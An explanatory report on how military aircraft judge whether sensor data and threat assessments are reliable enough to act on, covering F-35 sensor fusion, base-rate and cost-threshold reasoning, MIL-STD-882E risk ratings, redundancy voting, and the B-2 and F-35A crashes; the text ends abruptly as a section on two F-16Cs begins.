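# Judging whether sensor inputs and threat assessments can be relied on in military aircraft

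## How a military aircraft gets from a sensor reading to a decision

Military aircraft carry sensors that detect other aircraft, missiles and ground radars, along with instruments that measure the aircraft's own speed, height and position. Onboard software turns the readings into a picture of which objects are around the aircraft, where they are going, whose side they are on and how dangerous they are. Pilots act on that picture, often against objects too distant to see, and in a few emergencies the software acts without their input. A wrong picture can get the crew killed, or lead them to shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Engineers working years before a flight, the commanders who write the rules for using weapons, and the pilot all help decide when the picture is reliable enough to act on.

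The F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter flown by the United States and its allies, is a convenient example because its engineers have published an account of the whole process. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) traces the data from the sensors to the cockpit display and the weapons. All four authors worked for Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, so the paper is better evidence for what the design does than for how well it does it.

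### The sensors

- Radar transmits radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives a contact's direction, range and closing speed.
- Infrared sensors form an image from heat. They transmit nothing and give a precise direction, but usually no range unless a laser rangefinder helps.
- A radar warning receiver listens for other people's radars and compares each signal with the mission data, a file of known emitters that ground crews load before the flight.
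- A missile warning sensor watches for the heat of a missile. On the F-35, six fixed infrared cameras with overlapping fields of view do this job in every direction at once.
- Air data probes measure the pressure of the surrounding air, from which a computer works out airspeed and altitude.
- Inertial navigation adds up the aircraft's accelerations and rotations from a known starting point, and its error grows with time. Satellite navigation fixes the position from radio signals, which an enemy can jam.
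- Data links bring in what others have detected. Link 16 is a military radio network over which aircraft, ships and ground units share tracks and their own positions; F-35s flying together also have a private link that carries more detail.

Some of these sensors point outward, and they depend on others that measure the aircraft itself. A radar measures where a contact lies relative to its own antenna. Placing that contact on a map or passing it to another aircraft also requires the position and heading of the aircraft carrying the radar. On the F-35, the navigation system also supplies the radar and the infrared targeting sensor with rapid corrections for the aircraft's motion. A navigation fault can therefore shift every contact at once while the sensors' readings still match one another.

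### One contact, step by step

Suppose one of the F-35's six cameras detects a warm spot behind the left wing, where the forward-facing radar cannot reach. SLDinfo's *The F-35 and Advanced Sensor Fusion* puts the cameras' coverage at about 41,000 square degrees, which is the whole sphere, and the radar's at roughly 10,000. The camera's measurement provides a direction and a time but very little else. The software then directs any other sensor that can cover the same line of sight to search along it. The warning receiver might pick up a transmission from that bearing, or a wingman's radar might already be tracking the contact.

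Next the software has to decide whether the measurement belongs to an object it already tracks, a step called data association. If it gets this wrong, the display shows one aircraft as two, or two aircraft flying close together as one. Lemons and colleagues count the amount of data arriving from other F-35s among the biggest challenges of the design, because the software had to keep duplicate and false tracks off the screen. The last few software builds of the development phase went largely into removing those tracks. Aviation Today (2018) described the effort to make the sensor sharing work as difficult from the start, but reported that both the manufacturer and the military had by then come to like the result.

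Once the software has assigned the measurement to a track, it updates that track, which is its running estimate of the object's position, motion and identity. Combining reports from several sensors into one track is called sensor fusion. The position and velocity estimates come with a covariance, a set of numbers describing how large the error probably is in each direction. If only a camera has detected the object, the error is small across the line of sight and very large along it, so the region where the object might be is long and thin. Adding a range measurement from radar would immediately shrink that region.

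To identify a contact, the F-35's software estimates its affiliation, class and type, and attaches a confidence to each estimate. One input is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. In its 2021 radio navigation plan, the U.S. Department of Transportation calls this kind of surveillance cooperative because the target's own equipment supplies part of the information; plain radar is non-cooperative. A correct answer can confirm that the contact is friendly, but a missing answer doesn't rule that out, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

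About once a second, the software ranks the tracks and compares the accuracy and completeness of each with what the design requires. If a track falls short, the software requests more data, and a scheduler chooses a sensor mode to collect it. The new measurement goes back to the association step, and the loop starts again. The aircraft therefore already checks in a simple way whether its data are good enough, but only against thresholds that people set beforehand.

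Identifying a contact does not establish whether it is a threat. U.S. Air Force doctrine for air combat distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the contact is friend, foe or neutral; its type of platform; and its intent. In the doctrine's wording, the third level only "attempts to determine" intent, which no sensor measures. The F-35's three estimates cover the first two levels. Threat assessment also requires judging whether the contact can and probably will do harm, and how soon. Some of this is arithmetic. For example, a contact 60 kilometres away and closing at 600 metres per second arrives in 100 seconds. The rest must be inferred from behaviour and circumstances, and an airliner that has strayed off its route may behave much like an attacker.

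The chain ends with the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may open fire. F-35 pilots can program an assistant with the evidence and confidence that a declaration requires, and the software checks each track against those requirements. The results then go to the cockpit display, fire control and the countermeasures system.

In their doctrine for countering air and missile threats, the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish between the authority to identify a contact, the authority to commit forces against it (for example, by sending a fighter to intercept it), and the authority to engage it (to shoot). They define combat identification as a characterisation of the object accurate enough "to support an engagement decision". A 2023 revision slightly reworded the definition but kept this standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair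 Operations*. The accuracy required depends on the decision. When many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, the doctrine lets a commander accept weaker identification and a higher risk of hitting friendly forces so that fewer attackers get through.

### Four actions from the same chain

Flares are burning decoys that lure heat-seeking missiles away, and a pilot may have only seconds to release them. The sensor data can be crude, because it hardly matters who fired the missile or exactly where it came from, as long as a missile really is coming. A false warning wastes some of a limited stock of flares, but missing a real missile may mean losing the aircraft, so it makes sense to release flares even on weak evidence.

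An aircraft can pull up from terrain without identifying anything. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014. The system monitors the aircraft's state relative to the ground. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Its designers ranked its duties as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". They put preventing collisions last because pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, and an unneeded pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft. An automatic action that works as programmed but that the pilot did not need is called a nuisance activation. To avoid these, the system waits until after the moment when a human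 pilot would have reacted. By 2023 it was credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

Waiting that long is safe only if the aircraft's position, its motion and the stored height of the ground are all accurate. The pull-up therefore needs an accurate altitude, whereas a rough direction is enough for the flare dispenser.

A mistake in how software ranks targets may be more serious than it looks. The pilot can read the list and disagree with it, but the F-35's scheduler also allocates sensor time by priority, so a contact ranked too low could get too few of the measurements that would correct its rank.

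Firing a weapon uses the whole chain, which can now be split among several aircraft. Boeing (2025) announced in December that its MQ-28 Ghost Bat had shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile in Australia. The MQ-28 is a collaborative combat aircraft, meaning an uncrewed aircraft that flies and fights alongside crewed ones with considerable autonomy. A crewed F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft in the trial received the targeting data. Authorisation to engage came from the third aircraft, an E-7A radar aircraft carrying the operator in charge of the MQ-28. The MQ-28 then moved into position and fired. The Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025) confirms the shot.

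Boeing calls the engagement autonomous, which describes the flying more accurately than the decision to shoot. The target was a purpose-built drone, so the trial tested the links and handovers far more than identification. It does show what judging sensor inputs will increasingly involve, because the shooter relied on a track from another aircraft's sensors. The firing decision therefore depended on the accuracy of that track, the delay on the link and how closely the aircraft's data on each other's positions matched.

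### Four outcomes and the base rate

If the output is simplified to "threat" or "no threat", there are four possible outcomes. The table gives an invented example in which 20 of 2,000 contacts are real threats, and the system catches 90 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless contacts.

| | A threat is present (20) | No threat is present (1,980) |
|---|---|---|
| The system reports a threat | Correct alarm: 18 | False alarm: 99 |
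| The system reports no threat | Miss: 2 | Correct silence: 1,881 |

A false alarm is a warning or a hostile classification when no threat is present. A miss is a real threat that the system fails to report or classes as harmless. Both errors can have serious consequences in air defence. Some ships and ground-based missile batteries can identify contacts with no person involved, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this can lead to attacks on friends and civilians, or to "inadvertent protection for the enemy". Moving the threshold for declaring a threat reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires better data or better processing.

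The example system sounds respectable, yet just 18 of its 117 alarms are real, about 15 per cent. The cause is the base rate, which is how common real threats are among the objects that the system examines. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of threats that the system catches and *f* the share of harmless contacts that it flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

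With a base rate of 1 per cent, this gives the 15 per cent above. At a base rate of 50 per cent, as in the middle of a large air battle, the same system at the same threshold is right in about 95 per cent of its alarms. Pilots would learn to ignore the system on a quiet patrol and to trust it in the battle. People can therefore learn little from a system's accuracy figure unless they know where, and against what traffic, it was measured.

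### Integrity and consistency

Error rates describe a system's performance over many cases, but a pilot needs some sign of whether the current data are sound. Integrity is the assurance that data are correct within stated limits, or that the user will be warned in time when they are not. A satellite receiver has good accuracy but poor integrity if it is normally right to within a few metres but, on one day in a thousand, is wrong by two kilometres without warning.

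In civil air traffic control, the integrity required of position data depends on how the data is used. Many aircraft broadcast a position taken from satellite navigation, and controllers use it to keep them apart. The U.S. Department of Transportation requires the accuracy and integrity of those broadcasts to be sufficient for the separation that the airspace permits, such as 3 nautical miles near an airport or 5 en route. A broadcast might therefore be good enough for 5-mile separation but not for 3-mile separation. Most combat decisions have no equally clear numerical standard.

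Consistency means agreement between sensors, between aircraft sharing data, and between successive reports about the same object. It is the easiest check to make in flight, and disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lemons and colleagues attribute the gain from fusion to *independent* measurements, and independence is easy to lose. Two aircraft may report the same hostile contact because one of them got it from the other. Several supposedly independent sensors can also be wrong together from a single cause, which is called a common-cause failure, and their readings can then agree as closely as correct ones would.

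### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean a feeling about a machine, the act of using it, or a quality of the machine itself. Research on automation distinguishes these meanings. The standard definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which describes trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Hobbs and Li use the same wording for aircraft.

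Reliance is the behaviour of using automation, following it or leaving it engaged. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and still leave it off because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a simulator study of 17 military aviators in which self-reported trust did not predict how much they used the automation.

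A system's trustworthiness covers how well it performs, under which conditions, and whether it gives warning when it leaves those conditions. It does not depend on the pilot's opinion. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

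In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways in which reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of misuse. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The underlying fault was a failure of integrity in the navigation system. Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of those to designers who set the threshold without considering the base rate. In a study of the F-16's ground-avoidance system cited by Hobbs and Li, one pilot thought that a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off.

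Whether relying on a system counts as misuse depends on the system's state at that moment, and a good record over years may be a poor guide to that state. A radar warning receiver that has identified every emitter for a decade can still encounter one that is missing from its mission data. A navigation system may be jammed. A track accurate enough to send a fighter for a closer look may be far too imprecise to fire on. Pilots, and the designers who set thresholds on their behalf, therefore have to judge whether the data are good enough at that moment for a specific action, which is a narrower question than whether the system is reliable in general.

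## Setting how reliable the inputs must be for each decision

Engineers decide how good the data must be by starting with the action that depends on it. They ask what would happen if the aircraft acted on wrong data, and how wrong the data would have to be to cause that outcome.

In an invented example, an automatic pull-up clears the ground by 50 metres when everything works. The total height error must then stay under 50 metres on almost every pull-up, and engineers have to divide that allowance among the sources of error. If the aircraft's altitude may be out by 30 metres, the stored terrain height by 30 and the predicted flight path by 20, the combined error is about 47 metres, the square root of the sum of the squares. This calculation is valid only if the errors are independent. If a single fault pushes all three the same way, they add up to 80 metres and the aircraft hits the ground.

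### What to require of the data

The US Federal Radionavigation Plan, as quoted in GPS World, includes accuracy, availability, continuity and integrity among navigation users' requirements. Combat aircraft pass tracks to one another, so the age and origin of the data matter too. In the examples below, the aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second.

- Accuracy is how close a value is to the truth. The RNT Foundation's *PNT Terms Definitions* (2025), a glossary of navigation terms, describes an accuracy figure as meaningless without a statement of its uncertainty. "Accurate to 10 metres" could mean half the time or 999 times in 1,000, and a pull-up near the ground needs something close to the stricter reading.
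- Integrity needs two numbers: the largest tolerable error, and the chance of exceeding it without a warning.
- Time to alert is the longest acceptable delay between the data going bad and the warning. In six seconds the aircraft covers 1.5 kilometres, which may be harmless at high altitude but not in a mountain valley.
- Availability is the share of time in which the data meet the other requirements. At 99 per cent, a ten-hour mission has six minutes without usable data, and an enemy with a jammer can choose which six.
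- Continuity is the chance that data that are good when a manoeuvre begins stay good until it ends. Suppose that one data link drops out for a second in every 100, while another fails once a day for about 14 minutes. Both are available 99 per cent of the time. A missile that needs 40 seconds of updates would lose some of them on about 40 per cent of shots with the flickering link, but on only about one shot in 2,000 with the other, counting shots fired while the link is up.
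- Timeliness is the age of the data when someone uses them. A contact flying at 300 metres per second moves 600 metres while a report spends two seconds in transit. Software can project the track forward, but if the contact has meanwhile begun a 5 g turn, the projection will be about 100 metres out.
- Provenance is the record of where the data came from and what has happened to them since. For a track, it shows which sensor made the measurement and whether another aircraft's software has already merged it with other reports. For mission data, it shows which version the aircraft carries and who approved it.

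Tightening one requirement can make another harder to meet. A monitor that withdraws data at the slightest sign of error improves integrity but reduces availability and continuity, and a ground-avoidance system cannot prevent a crash after it has switched itself off.

### How sure to be before acting

Data that meet all these requirements still leave some doubt about whether a threat is real. How much doubt is tolerable depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence available, that the threat is real. Let C_fa be the cost of acting when there is no threat, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fa, and holding back has an average cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

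*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_fa,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

Someone has to decide how many wasted flare releases would be as bad as losing an aircraft and its crew. Only this ratio matters, so nobody has to put a price on the aircraft and crew.

Suppose that a missed missile is 1,000 times as bad as a needless release of flares. Releasing flares is then justified when the probability of a real missile exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If commanders count a wrongful kill as 20 times as bad as a missed enemy, a weapon shot is justified only when the probability that the target is an enemy exceeds 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

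If the standard is about 95 per cent, a pilot who fired only at contacts that just met it would be wrong once in every 21 shots. Anyone who finds that rate intolerable is treating a wrongful kill as more than 20 times as bad as failing to fire on a hostile aircraft, even if they would give a lower figure when asked.

C_miss should include only the loss that acting would have prevented. If flares defeat only half of the missiles, C_miss falls to 500 and the threshold for releasing flares doubles to about 0.2 per cent.

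### One missile warning, two decisions

Suppose that a missile warning sensor catches every launch but also gives one false alarm an hour, and that the aircraft meets one real launch in every 100 flying hours. Over those 100 hours the sensor gives 101 warnings, of which one is real, so a given warning has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. That is ten times the threshold for flares, so the aircraft should release them, but it is far below the 95 per cent needed to shoot at the supposed launcher.

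The same arithmetic gives the false-alarm rate that each decision can tolerate. Releasing flares on every warning remains worthwhile up to 1,000 false alarms per real launch, or ten an hour. For a warning to justify a shot by itself, the sensor could give only one false alarm for every 20 real launches, or one in 2,000 flying hours. That would require cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 2,000, and even a warning that was certain to be correct would not reveal who fired the missile. It is better to add evidence from other sensors, using Bayes' rule to update the probability.

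### MIL-STD-882E

The cost threshold applies to one decision at a time, but developers also have to show that dangerous errors will be rare enough across all of an aircraft's flying. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out the US military's method and defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability.

A mishap is catastrophic if, for example, it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps involve lesser injuries and losses. The table shows the risk level for each combination of severity and probability. Its example probabilities come from an appendix that is guidance rather than a requirement.

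| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

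Shooting down a friendly crew is catastrophic, so the risk is rated at least Medium, however improbable the error, unless the design eliminates the hazard. A system can still be used if its risk is rated High, but an official with the right authority must accept the risk, whatever its rating, before the system exposes anyone to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

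The numbers in the table are less scientific than they look. According to slides published by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, a committee chose them. There were too few levels for each to step down by a factor of ten, so the "remote" band covers a factor of 1,000. The figure of one in a million came from munitions work, where it seemed unachievable.

The choice of exposure unit alone can change a risk rating. The appendix allows flight hours, missile firings or the life of one item, among others. For example, a fatal error with a chance of just under one in a million per flight hour is improbable when measured by the hour, so the risk is Medium. Over an airframe life of 8,000 hours, its chance is about 0.8 per cent, which makes it occasional and the risk High. Developers must document the definition of exposure they use.

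When a risk is too high, developers should first try to remove the hazard through design, then add engineered safeguards, then warnings, and rely on procedures and training only as a last resort. Telling pilots to double-check doubtful tracks is therefore among the weakest remedies, and the Department of Defense advises against using procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises MIL-STD-882E for giving little detail on which measures suit which level of risk.

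### Software that acts or advises

Past data cannot supply a failure probability for software as they can for hardware, so the Department of Defense instead has developers combine the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control the software has. If the mishap could be catastrophic, they must do the following work.

| Control category | What the software does | Analysis required, besides in-depth safety testing |
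|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware with no possibility of safe intervention | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
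| Influential | Informs decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | Requirements and architecture |

Under these definitions, a missile warning display that requires an immediate response from the pilot needs the same scrutiny, down to the code, as software that controls hardware by itself. Having a person act on the warning does not reduce the scrutiny needed if that person has no time to check it. A display of tracks for a weapon shot might qualify as "redundant", but only if its safeguards are independent, and a common-cause failure could defeat them together. The Department's definition of software also includes computer data, so mission data arguably need the same scrutiny as the program that reads them.

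If developers skip any of the work required for the most critical functions, they must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk. The work raises confidence in the software, but only trials can establish its error rate.

Under the guidance, the risk from a known defect depends on how many safeguards or human actions could still prevent a catastrophic mishap. The risk is High if no independent safeguard remains, Serious if one safeguard or human action remains, Medium with two and Low with three. If a fault labels a friendly aircraft hostile and the pilot's consent is the only remaining check, the rating would be Serious. That rating would understate the risk if the faulty label is the only information the pilot has.

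The standard is still in use. The Department of the Air Force refers to its risk levels in *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement issued in May. But its future is in doubt. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and had not yet decided whether to revise or replace it.

### Where the numbers mislead

Nobody can measure how much worse one error is than the other, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Raising the weight on a wrongful kill from 20 to 100 moves the threshold from 95 to 99 per cent, which cuts the tolerable error from one shot in 21 to one in 101. Some conclusions hold despite this disagreement. With the sensor described above, for example, releasing flares makes sense as long as losing the aircraft is more than 100 times as bad as wasting a release.

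The harm from a needless release also changes during a flight. Suppose the aircraft has one load of flares left and another hour to fly in the same area. If the pilot releases it now, there is about a 1 in 100 chance that a later missile will arrive when the aircraft has no flares. If losing the aircraft is rated at 1,000, this adds 10 to the harm from a needless release. The threshold rises to about 1.1 per cent, slightly above the chance that the warning is real, so the pilot should now hold the flares.

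MIL-STD-882E puts one death and 300 deaths in the same severity category, so shooting down a friendly fighter and shooting down an airliner get the same severity rating in its risk matrix. The standard also defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death or damage. A wrongful kill fits that definition better than the loss of an aircraft to an enemy missile that its sensors failed to detect, so developers may have to limit missed detections through separate performance requirements.

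A change to the standard in September 2023 added civilian harm to its definitions and to the requirements that developers should consider. None of the amendments listed in Hales (2023), *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, alters the severity categories. The plan behind the change called for weapon features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. An abort reduces the harm from acting wrongly, because data that arrive after the shot can still correct the mistake. By the formula, it therefore lowers the certainty needed to fire.

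Base rates also shift between a quiet patrol and a battle, sometimes within minutes, and the right action can shift with them. On a transit flight through an area with one launch per 10,000 hours, only about one warning in 10,000 from the same sensor would be real, and releasing flares on every warning would waste them. Designers who set a threshold before a war therefore have to guess the base rate. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a webinar from a Pentagon information centre, describes a move from assessing equipment and operational risk separately towards assessing them together, which would require different hazard analyses.

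Averages can hide the dangerous conditions. Suppose that 90 of the sensor's 100 false alarms in 100 hours come from ten hours over burning oil wells, where nobody fires missiles. Overall, 1 per cent of warnings are real, but none of those over the wells are, compared with one in 11 during the rest of the flying.

Misses can also be concentrated in certain conditions. A sensor that detects half of the missiles coming out of the sun and all of the others will detect 99 per cent overall if one launch in 50 comes from that direction. An enemy who discovers the weakness will attack from the sun every time, and the detection rate will fall to 50 per cent. A requirement for 99 per cent detection therefore has to apply separately to each condition that an enemy can choose.

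## Checking the sensors that tell the aircraft its own state

An accuracy requirement protects the crew only if the aircraft can detect during the flight that a sensor no longer meets it. On a modern fighter, this matters most for the sensors that measure the aircraft's own state, because the pilot's stick sends a request to software, which works out how far to move each control surface. The force of the air grows with the square of the airspeed, so the same movement of a surface produces about seven times as much force at 400 knots as at 150. If the software has the wrong airspeed, it will move the surfaces too far or not far enough.

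The software also needs other measurements. Attitude is the aircraft's pitch and bank relative to the horizon. Angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing, and the wing stalls if this angle gets too large. Sideslip is the angle at which the air arrives from the left or right. Weight-on-wheels sensors detect whether the aircraft is standing on its landing gear, and the software may apply different control rules on the ground and in the air.

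### Checking one signal

A range check rejects values that the aircraft cannot reach, such as an airspeed of 5,000 knots. A rate check rejects values that change faster than the aircraft's state can. If an airspeed reading drops from 150 knots to 97 in a tenth of a second, the aircraft would have to slow at about 28 times the acceleration of gravity, so the reading must be false.

Both checks miss errors that grow slowly. If a probe ices over and its airspeed reading falls by one knot every second, the reading will be wrong by 53 knots in under a minute without breaking a sensible rate limit. Tighter limits would catch more of these errors, but they would also reject genuine readings, because hard manoeuvres and rough air can produce brief extremes. Designers can let a reading stay outside its limits for a short time before the software rejects the channel. A longer delay means the software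 rejects fewer good channels, but the aircraft flies on bad data for longer when the fault is real.

Neither check helps much with the weight-on-wheels signal, which has only two values, both normal, and is supposed to switch suddenly. Extra sensors on the other landing gear legs don't help if one cause keeps all the legs compressed. To detect the fault, the software has to compare the signal with other measurements, such as an airspeed of 250 knots or a height of 1,000 feet. The weight-on-wheels sensors on an F-35A that crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska in 2025 reportedly indicated that it was on the ground while it was flying.

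### Voting between channels

Suppose three airspeed channels read 151, 150 and 97 knots. Their average, 133, is badly wrong. Middle-value selection instead uses the middle reading, 150, and would still do so if the third channel read zero. The software also checks how far each channel is from the middle reading. The third is 53 knots away, so with a tolerance of, say, 10 knots, the software stops using it.

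Suppose that two channels share a fault and read 97 and 99 knots, while the third correctly reads 151. The middle value is 99, which is 52 knots from the third channel's reading, so the software discards the only correct reading. The remaining two channels agree to within 2 knots, and the data look healthier than before.

If the two faulty channels had erred in opposite directions and read 97 and 200, the vote would have given the correct 151. Voting can therefore tolerate some double faults, but it handles common-cause failures poorly because a single cause usually pushes the channels in the same direction.

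Common causes of failure also limit how much extra copies of a sensor improve reliability. Suppose each of three channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. But if 1 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects all three, that cause adds a chance of 1 in a million, about 33 times as much. A fourth identical channel would reduce the risk from independent failures but not the 1 in a million risk from the common cause.

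### Dissimilar sensors and a model of the motion

Sensors that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. Water can block a probe in the airflow, but it cannot reach the accelerometers of an inertial unit in the same way. Satellite navigation has other weaknesses, including deliberate jamming. All three may still depend on the same electrical supply.

Dissimilar sensors are harder to compare because they rarely measure the same quantity. Satellite and inertial navigation give speed over the ground, whereas a probe gives speed through the air, and the two differ because of the wind. A model of the aircraft's motion can partly solve this problem by predicting the current airspeed from the last trusted airspeed, the accelerations, engine thrust and weight.

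In the example above, suppose the readings from the two faulty channels fell from 150 knots to about 98 over ten seconds. A real loss of that size would require a steady deceleration of about 0.27 g. If the accelerometers recorded no such deceleration, the evidence favours the channel that the vote discarded.

The prediction becomes less accurate the longer it runs without a fresh measurement, and a sudden gust can change the airspeed while barely changing the ground speed. The model's inputs must also come from sources other than the sensors under test. If it takes the angle of attack from a faulty probe, its prediction may repeat the probe's error.

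### B-2, Guam, 2008

On 23 February 2008, a B-2 stealth bomber crashed while taking off from Andersen Air Force Base in Guam. Moisture had got into three of its 24 air data sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem*, which reports the findings of the lead investigator, Major General Floyd Carpenter. Those three disagreed with the other 21, so comparing the sensors revealed a problem. The aircraft's computers then recommended recalibration, and the ground crew recalibrated without first turning on the sensors' heaters to dry them.

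The calibration stored a correction based on wet sensors, which was wrong for dry ones, and every later calculation used it. GPS Daily's *B-2 Accident Report Released* (2008), a copy of the Air Force's announcement, reports that the result was an inaccurate airspeed and a negative angle of attack.

During the takeoff run, the cockpit display showed an airspeed 12 knots above the true one. A warning light came on for several seconds. The crew had to decide at 100 knots whether to continue the takeoff. The display showed more than 100 knots, and they continued. At a displayed speed of 140 knots, for example, a 12-knot error would leave the wing with about 16 per cent less lift than the crew expected.

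A negative angle of attack means the air is striking the wing from above. Just after liftoff, the flight computers responded to this false value by pitching the nose up to about 30 degrees. The bomber was heavy, slow and close to the ground, and the pilots could not recover it. Both ejected when the left wingtip touched the ground.

Comparing airspeed with speed over the ground might have exposed the error, but wind can cause a difference close to 12 knots. Suppose that gusts give the comparison a standard deviation of 5 knots. An alarm set at 10 knots would catch a 12-knot error about two times in three, but it would also sound on roughly one good takeoff in 20. Crews would abandon far more takeoffs because of false alarms than because of a wet sensor.

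Carpenter told Stars and Stripes that during a 2006 deployment to Guam, two years before the crash, a few maintainers had noticed moisture in some sensors and begun switching on the heaters as part of their own checks. Other maintainers never heard of this solution, and it didn't become a standard step because the problem was rare and recalibration usually fixed it. AviationPros' *Air Force* (2008), which put the loss at $1.4 billion, reports that Carpenter thought the crash could probably have been avoided if the technique had spread through the B-2 force.

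### F-35A, Hill Air Force Base, 2022

The software of an F-35A failed in a different way at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on 19 October 2022. It rejected bad readings much as designed, but the way it switched to other data made the aircraft uncontrollable. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from the flight data recorder.

An F-35A has a probe and a set of flush pressure ports on each side. Air data software combines their readings into values such as angle of attack and sideslip. An onboard model of the F-35's aerodynamics and engine uses those values to predict how the aircraft will respond to each movement of its control surfaces, and the flight control software uses that prediction to choose the movements. This model is used to control the aircraft, and it depends on the same air data that a model for checking the sensors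 would have to test.

The aircraft was the third of four to land and flew into the turbulent wake of the one ahead. Although every sensor was working, the disturbed air affected the probes and pressure ports on both sides at once, making it a common cause of error. The software excluded the left probe. The right probe's readings then went in and out of limits several times, and each time the software switched from its primary source of air data to a backup and back.

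A sudden change of source could jerk the control surfaces, so the software added a smoothing value to the model at each switch. Each value was meant to fade over about four seconds, and the design assumed there would be only one switch. When several switches occurred within three seconds, the software added new values before the old ones had faded, and they accumulated.

An invented example shows how quickly these errors can add up. Suppose each switch adds a 4-degree offset, always in the same direction, which fades evenly over four seconds. A single switch causes an error of at most 4 degrees, but six switches half a second apart bring it to 4 + 3.5 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 1.5, or 16.5 degrees. At Hill, the software's calculated angle of attack ended up more than 40 degrees from the real one.

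| Seconds before ejection | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The aircraft enters the wake |
| 7 | A caution tells the pilot that air data are degraded |
| 6 | The aircraft leaves the wake, and the pilot selects full afterburner to abandon the landing |
| 3 | The left wing drops sharply |
| 2 | The aircraft is out of control |
| 0 | The pilot ejects about 200 feet above the ground |

The pilot felt a slight rumble, received a caution about the left probe, and then found that the aircraft was not responding properly. The right probe's excursions triggered no warning, and nothing in the cockpit showed that the model was diverging from actual conditions. A test pilot watching from the ground saw the control surfaces moving very fast and very far, and the jet flying 30 to 40 degrees sideways, while the normal limit for commanded sideslip in that phase of flight is 8 degrees.

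The board named the air data errors as the cause and found that the pilot had contributed by following the previous aircraft too closely, at about 3,600 feet instead of the 9,000 required that day. A wingman had heard that the wider spacing applied but did not pass it on, although the board thought every pilot in the formation should have known this from the reported wind. The board's simulator trials suggest that the software was more to blame. When the investigators reproduced the switching between data sources without any wake, the simulated jet went out of control every time, and more aggressive corrections by the pilot made the loss of control more violent.

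F-35s had flown more than 600,000 hours with no known earlier case, even though most of the pilots interviewed had regularly encountered wake turbulence. One loss in 600,000 hours is about 1.7 per million hours, which makes the risk Serious under MIL-STD-882E if developers calculate the rate per flight hour. A single event gives only a very rough estimate of the true rate. Air Combat Command, which released the findings, valued the aircraft at about $166.3 million.

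### Two F-16Cs in South Korea, 2023

An F-16 pilot in cloud cannot see the horizon and must judge the aircraft's attitude from instruments. The main attitude display takes its data from a unit that combines satellite and inertial navigation, and there is also a standby attitude indicator. If the two disagree, the pilot cannot tell from these readings alone which one is wrong.

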